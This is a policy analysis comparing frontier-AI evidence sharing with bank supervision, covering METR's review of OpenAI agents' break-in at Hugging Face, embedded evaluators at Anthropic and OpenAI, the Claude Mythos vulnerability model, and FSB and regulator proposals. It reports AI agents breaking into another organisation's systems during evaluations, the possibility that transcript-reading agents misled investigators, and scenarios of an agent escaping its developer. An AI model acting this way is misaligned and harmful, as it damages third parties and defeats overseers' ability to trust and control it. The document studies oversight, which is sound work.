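By its own terms, the order creates no licensing requirement, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, so a developer can decline, but it may not feel entirely free to. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days.

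An international network has linked the British and American institutes with similar bodies elsewhere since 2024. Its first joint test used a Meta model that anyone could download, so the testers needed no confidential access. The network has helped its members compare testing methods, but it is not publicly known to pool confidential results as the BIS hub does for bank supervisors.

Developers also share confidential information with each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. They might share, for example, a new way to get past a model's safeguards. The Forum was also set up to share information with governments and civil society, but the agreement is between its member firms, so a rival developer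 may learn of a dangerous flaw before any government does.

### What METR saw at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how its agents had behaved during the break-in at Hugging Face. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their conclusions, but readers cannot see most of the evidence.

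The day before the first visit, METR published a proposal on how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The Decoder lists the access METR asked for, which is a useful basis for comparison.

| What METR wants for a thorough investigation | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | It could run one of the two models, but not the one behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, which OpenAI said it had not redacted, though many had small gaps |
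| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the effect of training was outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI also excluded the quality of its safeguards, its own investigation and a later compromise of its infrastructure. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

The investigation was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200, including some they already had. If they had stopped after two days, they would have read only about a fifth of the transcripts they eventually used. METR says the later visits led it to expand and revise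 the report significantly.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Readers learn more from this than from the IMF's general warning that a technical note may contain deletions, although they still have to trust METR.

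METR disclosed that it relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts because they were so long. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and METR said it could not rule out that the agents had misled it.

The researchers also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this worry affected their judgment during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. A bank examiner has less reason to worry, because the bank cannot refuse the next examination.

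### Evaluators with a desk in the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord on outside evaluation, but it did not specify how evaluators should work.

The hardest question was who would control publication. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. But OpenAI's older terms, in force in November 2025, required evaluators who tested an unreleased model to get its permission to publish, according to the Future of Life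 Institute (2025). Evaluators who worked independently on a released model did not need permission.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's team had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether models might secretly work against their developers. The table compares Apollo's terms at OpenAI with METR's at Anthropic.

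| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Main limits | No customer data or legally privileged information, and normally no model architecture | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not on an approved list |
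| What the company can remove | Narrow categories of information, defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| What the evaluator can say about it | That it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing the content | How redactions affect its conclusions |

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe METR's terms. METR staff outside the team doing this work cannot see its material, even if they work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic gives other evaluators more restrictive terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, still needs approval to publish.

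Apollo's most unusual restriction is that it cannot publish what OpenAI staff say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo might establish this from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits an essential part of the agreement.

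In his blog review of the terms, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. The comparison with METR's terms at Anthropic supports his argument. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, also complained that no evaluator at OpenAI can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

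Staff may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dispute could make other employees more cautious.

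Financial ties to an AI company can also compromise an evaluator. METR takes no payment for its assessments. Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Faculty directly for its work. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

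Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. An examiner has a legal right to be in the bank, which does not choose its examiners. METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, whereas an American bank examiner cannot publish a bank's rating.

METR has since reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, but it was already doing such reviews before its team moved in. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators will become more attractive targets as they collect secrets from several developers, as the OCC did.

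### Does any of this evidence reach the UN panel?

The UN panel's published mandate gives it no right to confidential data, and the *International AI Safety Report* is not known to have one either. A developer could still volunteer unpublished material to either.

The UN panel issued its brief on the Hugging Face incident in September, after METR published its report. The panel could use METR's published findings, but METR's agreement with OpenAI gave the panel no right to the transcripts behind them.

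Tucker and colleagues criticise the panel for relying heavily on developers' own evidence for its claims about what AI can do, while warning about developers' self-assessment. They want the panel to explain how it takes this reliance into account, and to publish its members' financial and other interests. Members of the EU's scientific panel already have to publish theirs. These changes would help readers judge the panel's conclusions, but would not give the panel new evidence.

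Access is also uneven between countries. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models. Developers cooperated on all 12 reports about American models and on none of the three about Chinese models. Outsiders can download and test many Chinese models without permission, but testing a model does not show how its developer trained it or what happened when the developer's staff used it.

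## What happened when financial regulators asked about Claude Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find serious flaws in software used by banks worldwide. Finance officials wanted to know how great the danger was, and unlike the UN panel, they could ask through a long-established network. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, reportedly asked Anthropic to brief the FSB's members, and the company reportedly agreed. No public account shows whether the briefing took place.

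### Why did the model worry banks?

Attackers often break into a bank through a flaw in its software. The software's maker can issue a correction, called a patch, but only once it knows about the flaw. Finding a serious flaw used to take skilled people a long time.

Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a Notice & Comment essay by Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's candidate at Cornell Law School. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but it let selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems through a programme called Project Glasswing. By May about 40 had access, including Amazon, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

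Anthropic counted the flaws itself, and a company that calls its model dangerous is also advertising how capable it is. But the organisations with access could test the claim on their own software. In *When machines attack*, a BIS paper published that September, Yong (2026) called frontier models a "game changer" for cyber threats because they can find a flaw and write a working attack with little human help. He added that the models can also help defenders.

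An invented example shows why access to Mythos mattered. Suppose Mythos finds a flaw in a database program that a New York bank and a Nairobi bank both use, and the program's maker releases a patch on 1 June. The New York bank has Mythos, so it has known about the flaw since early May and is ready to install the patch at once. The Nairobi bank needs three weeks to test the patch. During that time, attackers can work out the flaw from the patch and break into any bank that has not installed it. The patch also does not fix programs that the Nairobi bank wrote itself, and the bank cannot use Mythos to check them.

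The restricted release therefore helped banks without access, but less and later. These banks had little time. According to Realtid's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, a Swedish news report, the IMF found that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, software makers had barely managed to fix a flaw before attackers used it. That share was 20 percentage points higher than in 2025.

### A meeting with no public record

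On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo to a meeting at the Treasury. They also invited JPMorgan's chief executive, who could not attend.

According to Notice & Comment, the officials privately described what Mythos could do, and the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. Someone may have taken notes, but neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve released an account of the meeting, and both declined to answer reporters' questions.

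Shah argues that the lack of a record could hurt the banks. If hackers later broke into one of them, shareholders might claim that its directors had ignored a warning, and nobody could show what the warning had been. He wants the agencies to write a confidential summary of any such meeting and send it to everyone who attended. He accepts that officials have reasons to avoid a written record, which can surface in a lawsuit and limit what they do next time. Although he does not discuss it, American supervisors could also have offered a summary to foreign colleagues under their existing MoUs.

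The Federal Reserve could not check the warning by running Mythos Preview because it lacked access to the model for at least three months, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a repost of a July CNBC story. The Federal Reserve declined to comment, and CNBC could not establish whether it had since gained access. Bank examiners normally know more about a danger than any one bank does, but JPMorgan could use the model before its supervisor could.

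### What could the FSB find out from its own members?

Authorities in other countries had less access to the evidence. FSB representatives discussed Mythos on 15 April, during the IMF and World Bank meetings, amid concern that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to the model. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB's main committee for monitoring risks, said publicly that the FSB would share the available information "so that everybody is working with the right information". He also said there was no immediate attack or crisis (*Business Standard's Financial Stability Board to share insights on Anthropic's Mythos*).

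The FSB started gathering information within ten days of Anthropic's announcement. It could move fast because its members already met regularly and did not need a new agreement to share information. After the 2008 crisis, by contrast, the same governments took more than three years to open the data hub at the BIS.

But the FSB could only circulate what its members knew. A member might report what Anthropic had told it, or that its banks were rushing to install patches. Such reports could stop officials from acting on rumours, but many second-hand accounts of the same company briefing would not be an independent test. Macklem's committee had to weigh Mythos against private credit and the energy crisis, and it could at least use supervisors' own data to assess the other two.

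At Columbia University that month, Bailey said Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". He asked how far the model could identify flaws in other systems that attackers could exploit, which was still unanswered. Anthropic was the obvious company to ask.

### Did Anthropic brief the FSB?

On 18 May the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to brief finance ministries and central banks on the flaws Mythos had found in the financial system's defences. The story, which The Irish Times also carried, cited two unnamed people who said Bailey had asked for the briefing. The FSB and Anthropic declined to comment. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*.

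The Financial Times also reported, without identifying its source, that the White House had asked Anthropic not to distribute the model more widely and that the company had agreed. A briefing would have been compatible with that request, because officials can hear about a model without using it. Anthropic had already agreed to give general briefings to some organisations outside the United States, including the European Commission.

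The FSB's membership may have limited what Anthropic was willing to tell it. Its members include officials from China and Saudi Arabia as well as close American allies, and a detailed list of unpatched flaws would be as useful to an attacker as to a bank. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by describing only the kinds of flaw Mythos found and how quickly it found them, but it is unknown whether it did. No agenda or findings from the meeting are public, but this doesn't prove that the meeting never happened, since the FSB does much of its work in private.

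| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| US officials warned bank chiefs on 7 April | Press reports and the account in Notice & Comment, but no official record |
| The FSB gathered and shared members' information | Macklem's public statement |
| Bailey asked for a briefing and Anthropic agreed | Two unnamed people |
| The White House asked Anthropic not to widen access | A newspaper report that gives no source for the request |
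| Anthropic briefed the FSB | No public confirmation |

### When access can disappear

On 9 June Anthropic launched two more Mythos-class models, with safeguards against misuse (*PYMNTS's Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*, 2026). Days later Anthropic had to disable these models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide because of American export controls. The US government at one point restricted Mythos to US nationals, according to Seers (2026) in *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB*.

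Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister and a former chair of the FSB, said the shutdown showed the danger of relying on a few AI models. Stan (2026), in *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis, warns of AI*, reports that he compared it to the systemic risks of 2008. The comparison is loose, because no bank is known to have failed as a result of the shutdown, but he identified a second problem with access. A foreign bank that used one of these models to look for flaws could lose it overnight because of a decision its own government had no say in.

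That month, G7 leaders said the risks from frontier AI required financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information and coordinate, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks*. Bailey had reportedly asked for such an exchange at least a month earlier.

### What did Bailey tell the G20?

Bailey's letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors came out on 31 August, almost five months after Anthropic's announcement. In it, he called cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI. Bailey (2026) warned that the technology could change the speed, scale and economics of attacks and undermine confidence across the financial system.

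The letter told banks to prepare for an attack that disrupts many firms at once, or a supplier they share, and to be able to rebuild important systems from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines, when nothing on the old ones is safe to use. It also pointed out that many jurisdictions had no protocols for developing, releasing and deploying advanced models. According to Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*, Bailey wrote that differences between countries' laws and defences could become a weakness.

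He wanted governments to prioritize safe and responsible release "on a global basis". This could mean that every country should control dangerous models, that banks in every country should get the useful ones, or both. European officials would probably have welcomed the second reading. Either way, he was writing to finance ministers and central bankers, who in most countries do not decide how a company may release an AI model.

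The FSB (2026) said it was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". The Greek site InfoCom reported in *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026) that the FSB was looking at how financial firms could safely use frontier models for defence and how they could recover from severe disruption. Both tasks concern firms that the FSB's members supervise.

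Bailey's letter, published on 12 October, again listed AI among the risks to the financial system, alongside government bond markets and private credit. According to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026), the letter also introduced the FSB's final guidance on AI adoption and said safe adoption would stay on the agenda in 2027.

### Guidance for a different problem

The FSB had published a draft of that guidance on 10 June. It offered 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI, on matters such as the board's responsibilities, testing and human oversight. The FSB said it had not developed them to address the recent risks from frontier models, although some would help firms respond. It also did not intend them as an international standard.

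Two of the 12 practices were closely related to the Mythos problem. One advised firms to include AI-related attacks in their security exercises, share relevant information and, where appropriate, use AI for defence. The other dealt with technology suppliers, including the danger of depending on too few of them. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also acknowledged, in a footnote, the risk that criminals would misuse models that can find and exploit flaws on their own. But a bank that followed all 12 practices could still not know what an unreleased model could do to it.

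The final version came out on 15 October, and its main reported changes concerned AI agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version advises firms to supervise agents more closely in riskier uses and decide in advance when an agent must ask a person for approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", warning that agents do not reason like humans. The final report says some advanced models may greatly increase the speed and scale of cyberattacks, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

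### Back to the banks

By October supervisors were using their existing power to question banks. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC asked whether banks used Chinese-developed models, what limits they set on AI agents and how they could shut an agent down. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed people, reported these questions. The ECB gave euro-area banks until 31 October to explain how they would deal with the new threats.

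These answers can show whether a bank is ready for an attack, but they reveal little about the next model, which the bank may not have seen either. Vesti's *Страх от ИИ удар по банките*, a Bulgarian account of the same Reuters story, says European banks and regulators had complained about their limited access to Mythos and feared that American banks would get new models first.

The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors also agreed in Bangkok that month to hold joint exercises simulating AI-driven attacks. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced this on the record. Private banks may take part in some scenarios. The exercises can test whether authorities know whom to call and whether their crisis manuals work, without requiring a developer to reveal anything confidential.

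### What the network could not supply

The FSB gave its members trusted contacts, a quick way to compare what they knew, and a chair whose warnings reached every G20 finance ministry. This may have been enough for the most urgent task, because a bank can install patches faster and improve its backups without knowing exactly how Mythos works, and its supervisor can press it to do so.

It was much less useful for judging how serious the threat was. If Anthropic had been a bank, Bailey could have asked its home supervisor, which would have had the power to demand the test results and probably an MoU for sharing them. No American authority had comparable power over an AI developer, and the European Commission's powers did not begin until August. Bailey therefore had to rely on Anthropic's goodwill, and his members could not check its answers unless it also let them test the model.

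The White House appears to have had more influence over who could use Mythos than any financial regulator did. A bank's home supervisor can also favour its own country, but it has accepted some duty to keep foreign supervisors informed. Nobody in the US government is known to have accepted such a duty for Mythos.

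## Which parts of the financial arrangements would work for frontier AI?

Bank supervisors can share confidential evidence because a home authority has the power to demand it and a foreign authority has a duty to protect it. Most proposals to borrow from finance would create the home authority that AI lacks, but few specify what it should share with other countries. New laws could supply the powers and secrecy duties, but making governments want to share would be harder. Published averages would also conceal much less about each firm if they covered three developers instead of a hundred banks.

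### Could AI developers have bank-style supervisors?

Peter Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that these companies should be supervised. Under supervision, as he describes it, officials can obtain a company's private information without opening an investigation and use their own judgement about what to do with it.

The law would require companies to accept supervision before doing certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. A supervised developer would report regularly on its work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, observe internal meetings and interview staff at any level. At first they might do little except spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme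 case, revoke the developer's licence.

This approach suits a field in which nobody knows which dangers will matter. It would also let officials see models that a company uses internally but has not released. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) similarly argues that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Bank examiners also judge the whole bank rather than each loan product.

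Wills lists several drawbacks of supervision. Supervisors may use their discretion arbitrarily, or become too deferential to companies that could offer them much higher salaries. Their duties may expand to include lesser problems, and hackers may target their files. In his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he accepts that supervisors sometimes have real power with little accountability. He concludes that none of these problems is serious enough to undermine the approach.

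The record of bank supervision makes that conclusion look optimistic. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), by former Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo, starts from the spring of 2023, when the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in American history occurred. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had both powers Wills describes but still acted too slowly.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar lesson from Credit Suisse. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, had raised concerns about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest ones. The paper also compares bank supervisors with the evaluators whom Anthropic has let into its offices, and finds that the evaluators lack pay that does not depend on the company, a known sequence of steps from a question to an order, and the power to stop something.

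Their remedy is a fund that all participating developers would pay into, and a person outside the chief executive's control who could block a short list of actions, such as letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment. A contract could set this up before any law exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that American bank supervision began this way, before the country had a central bank. The New York clearing house inspected members rumoured to be in trouble, published the results and expelled any that failed. But a bank needed the clearing house to do business, while a developer can leave a voluntary scheme and keep selling its models.

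### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a different kind of body in July 2026. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers with the industry's money, under the supervision of the SEC. The AI version would work as follows:

1. A US standards body sets benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models, and updates them as AI improves.
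2. Developers submit such models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the models for dangerous abilities and signs of deception.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.
5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the leading developers.

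Peers' *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft welcomed the idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted outside testing and wanted the United States to set the terms. This suggests that developers would accept some outside testing. It is weaker evidence that the design is sound, because all three men run companies that the body would oversee.

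Critics object to that. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race it wants to slow. CNBC reports that the idea has been compared to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, think the FINRA form could work but ask five questions about any such body:

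- Is it independent of the companies that pay for it?
- Can it handle findings that are themselves national security secrets?
- Will allied governments and the public accept its judgements?
- Does it have guaranteed access to models, and staff who can test them?
- Can it measure what it claims to measure?

Before 2008, firms that sold mortgage securities paid credit-rating agencies to rate those securities, and many with top ratings later collapsed. Nguyen and colleagues cite this example and would therefore let developers pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. Outside institutions would do the testing. Developers would have to commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

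Anthropic proposes requiring developers to hire evaluators with no other financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under the proposal, a rating and assignment system would stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. The assignment rule matters most here, because a developer that chooses its own evaluator can replace one that criticises it. Bank supervisors often depend on fees from banks too, but a bank cannot stop paying a supervisor that criticises it.

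Another weakness of Hassabis's plan is that the 30-day review would have begun too late to cover the attack on Hugging Face, which agents carried out during OpenAI's internal evaluations. Nguyen and his colleagues want evaluators to have access to unreleased systems as well, which would help fill this gap.

The White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal in July, but in September it settled for the voluntary accord.

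### Who has copied Basel and the FSB?

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Pranav Mehta, 2026) copies the Basel rules most directly. Just as banks must hold more capital against riskier assets, developers would have to give riskier models more testing, tighter limits on what they can connect to, and a slower rollout. The scheme estimates a model's risk by multiplying the computing power used to train it, how independently it can act, and how many systems and people it can reach. The largest developers would face extra requirements, as G-SIBs do, and requirements would rise across the industry when AI was improving unusually fast.

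Another of Mehta's measures counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave:

**Testing score = hours × independence × access**

The access weight is 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's inner workings and 0.2 for those who can only use it as a customer does. Mehta calls these weights placeholders. If a developer's own staff have an independence weight of 0.3 and test a model for 1,000 hours with full access, they earn 300 points. Fully independent outsiders who test it for 1,000 hours with customer access earn 200, but would earn 1,000 with full access. The comparison is useful because developers often advertise the hours of testing and say less about the access testers had.

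Each country would have a coordinator to collect reports, and the coordinators would use a common form and recognise each other's work. They would look for links between companies, such as one trick that defeats the safeguards of two developers' models. Exercises with invented attacks would test the system, somewhat as stress tests do for banks. Nobody has yet tried the scheme, and Mehta admits that it could look rigorous without having the conditions that make bank ratios work.

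Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, has proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the FSB. It would work with national authorities to limit and respond to disruption from AI, while a separate global body would establish the facts. But the FSB depends on members that can question banks in their own countries. An AI board set up today would mostly bring together officials who have to ask companies to cooperate voluntarily, as Bailey did with Mythos.

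### Who would check the national regulators?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that national regulators oversee developers and an international organisation check the regulators. One of its models is the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' defences against money laundering. Countries would agree on minimum standards, and the organisation would certify those that met them. Certified countries would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

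A country that failed to enforce the ban could lose its own certificate. Suppose nine countries hold certificates and a tenth loses its own. Normally, each of the nine would be tempted to keep trading with the tenth and let the others bear the cost of the ban. Under this rule, a country that keeps trading with the tenth risks losing access to the other eight markets.

The design also limits who sees a developer's secrets, because the international inspectors assess the regulator and would not normally need the developer's files. The IMF's assessments and the securities regulators' entrance test work in a broadly similar way.

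The countries with the most to hide can also refuse inspection most easily. The United States did not have an IMF assessment until 2010. Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a collection of studies of international bodies, describes the same problem at the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspections are compulsory for treaty members without nuclear weapons but voluntary for the five official nuclear powers. An organisation that certified forty countries but not the United States or China would not cover most frontier AI.

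### What did finance have that AI lacks?

These proposals would have to meet five conditions that helped bank supervisors share evidence.

| Condition | What finance had | What frontier AI has | Could the gap close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A home authority with legal power | Examiners who could demand a bank's records | Strong powers in the EU, but not in the United States, where most leading developers are | Yes, with a new American law |
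| Comparable measures | Sums of money and, over time, common formulas | Scores that depend on how somebody ran the test | Partly, and soonest for incidents |
| A mutual interest in sharing | Banks that operated, and could fail, in each other's countries | Evidence concentrated in countries that see AI as a source of power | Partly among allies, much less with China |
| Equal secrecy duties | National secrecy laws, matched through MoUs | A secrecy law in the EU, and mostly contracts for outside evaluators | Yes, except perhaps for classified findings |
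| A remedy for bad results | New capital, with public money as a last resort | Delaying, repairing or withdrawing a model | Mostly before release, and less afterwards |

A bank's home supervisor normally knows the most about it, but in frontier AI a host regulator has the stronger legal powers. The European Commission has more power to question American developers than any US federal agency does. The US government shut down two Anthropic models for 18 days, so it can apparently stop a model more easily than it can inspect one. President Trump has praised the companies' "self-policing", which makes an early law unlikely, though some developers now want one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in November.

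AI test scores can be hard to compare because developers may run the same test differently. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a test network each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. A developer that allows one attempt would report 20%, while one that allows ten and counts any success would report 89% for the same model. A common protocol could fix this, but officials would still have to decide what either number meant for a real hospital or power station.

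Some facts are easier to compare. Regulators could count serious incidents once they agreed on a definition. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long independent experts took to check it. They warn that comparing the two times does not measure safety, since a long review can still be a bad one.

Mutual interest is the hardest condition to create by law. A British bank supervisor who wants information about an American bank's London office can offer information about British banks in New York in return. Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so their governments have no similar evidence to exchange. They can instead offer testing skills, access to their markets and reports of attacks on their own networks, which may be enough among allies.

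An arrangement with China would be more difficult. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports Chinese concern that American calls to slow down are a coordinated effort to hold China back. Amodei's plan gives some grounds for this concern, because it includes restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. But China and the United States would both suffer if an AI agent escaped from its developer and attacked computers at random, so they could exchange warnings about such incidents even if they shared nothing else. Rosenbacke and his co-authors point out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites after 1987. Both sides had missiles to show, so that exchange was more equal than most exchanges about AI would be.

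Secrecy duties are easier to copy, but the material they would protect is more dangerous. A leaked examination report could ruin a bank, while a leaked description of how a model designed a weapon could help anyone who read it, for years. Nguyen and colleagues observe that no FINRA examination has produced information that was itself a national security asset. They suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings that stay with the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They want these levels fixed before the first classified finding because officials otherwise tend to classify more and more. Classification could also stop even a friendly government from receiving the evidence it most needs.

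Remedies are easier in AI than in banking in one respect, because bad news about an unreleased model does not make it more dangerous, whereas bad news about a bank can start a run. The developer can usually withhold the model while it works on the problem, losing sales but leaving no customers who need to be rescued.

The position is worse after release. Mehta notes that AI has no equivalent of a central bank that can lend during a crisis, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A developer that delays may also lose customers to faster rivals. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown is meant to address this, but rivals cannot simply agree on it among themselves. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei acknowledging that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

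### When an average gives the secret away

The Basel Committee can publish averages from its impact studies because so many banks take part. Suppose 100 banks report an average of 20 serious computer incidents each, or 2,000 in total. A bank that had 12 can subtract its own figure and learn that the other 99 had 1,988 in total, which tells it almost nothing about any one rival.

Now suppose three AI developers report 12, 18 and 30 incidents. The average is again 20, and the total is 60. The developer with 12 subtracts its own figure and learns that the other two had 48 between them. If the developer with 18 has already published its number, the first developer can also work out that the third had 30.

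The usual alternatives do not work well either.

| What an authority publishes | With 100 banks | With three developers |
|---|---|---|
| The average | Each bank learns the total for 99 others | Each developer learns the total for two others |
| The highest, lowest and middle figures | A few banks' figures, without names | Every developer's figure, without names |
| An average with a random error added | An error of about 0.5 | An error of about 17 |

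The last row assumes that a firm could have had anything from 0 to 50 incidents. To hide any one firm's figure, the authority adds a random error of about 50 to the total. This hardly changes the average for 100 banks, but with three developers it could turn an average of 20 into 3 or 37, which would be useless.

It makes more sense for authorities to work out which information needs to be secret than to publish wide ranges or wait until the figures are old. Bank supervisors often withhold a bank's name because publishing it could start a run. With AI, the greater danger usually comes from the technical details, such as the steps a model took to break into a network. An authority could therefore publish that a named developer had 30 incidents and keep those details private. It would have to make exceptions, for instance if attackers could infer from the number that a model's safeguards were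 currently weak.

This would suit the public better than an average, though developers would dislike it. Published stress tests already name each bank.

### Were bank measures any better at first?

Defenders of an AI version can fairly reply that bank supervisors also started with poor measures. The first Basel capital rules, in 1988, generally treated loans to strong and weak companies as equally risky. In 2010, European supervisors passed two Irish banks that needed a rescue within months. Mehta points out that nobody could measure the links between the largest banks until after decades of reporting.

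Banks also gamed the better measures that followed. Many calculate their risk-weighted assets with their own models, and a bank can choose assumptions that make the total smaller. The final version of Basel III limits the benefit by requiring the total to be at least 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. Mehta would similarly require AI developers to apply standard tables and publish the result next to their own estimate. An auditor could then investigate any large difference.

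Evidence is worth collecting even while the measures are imperfect, but early scores should not be treated as a guarantee. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's testing process and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one model on one date is soon outdated. They also want the new body to say plainly that its first findings are provisional.

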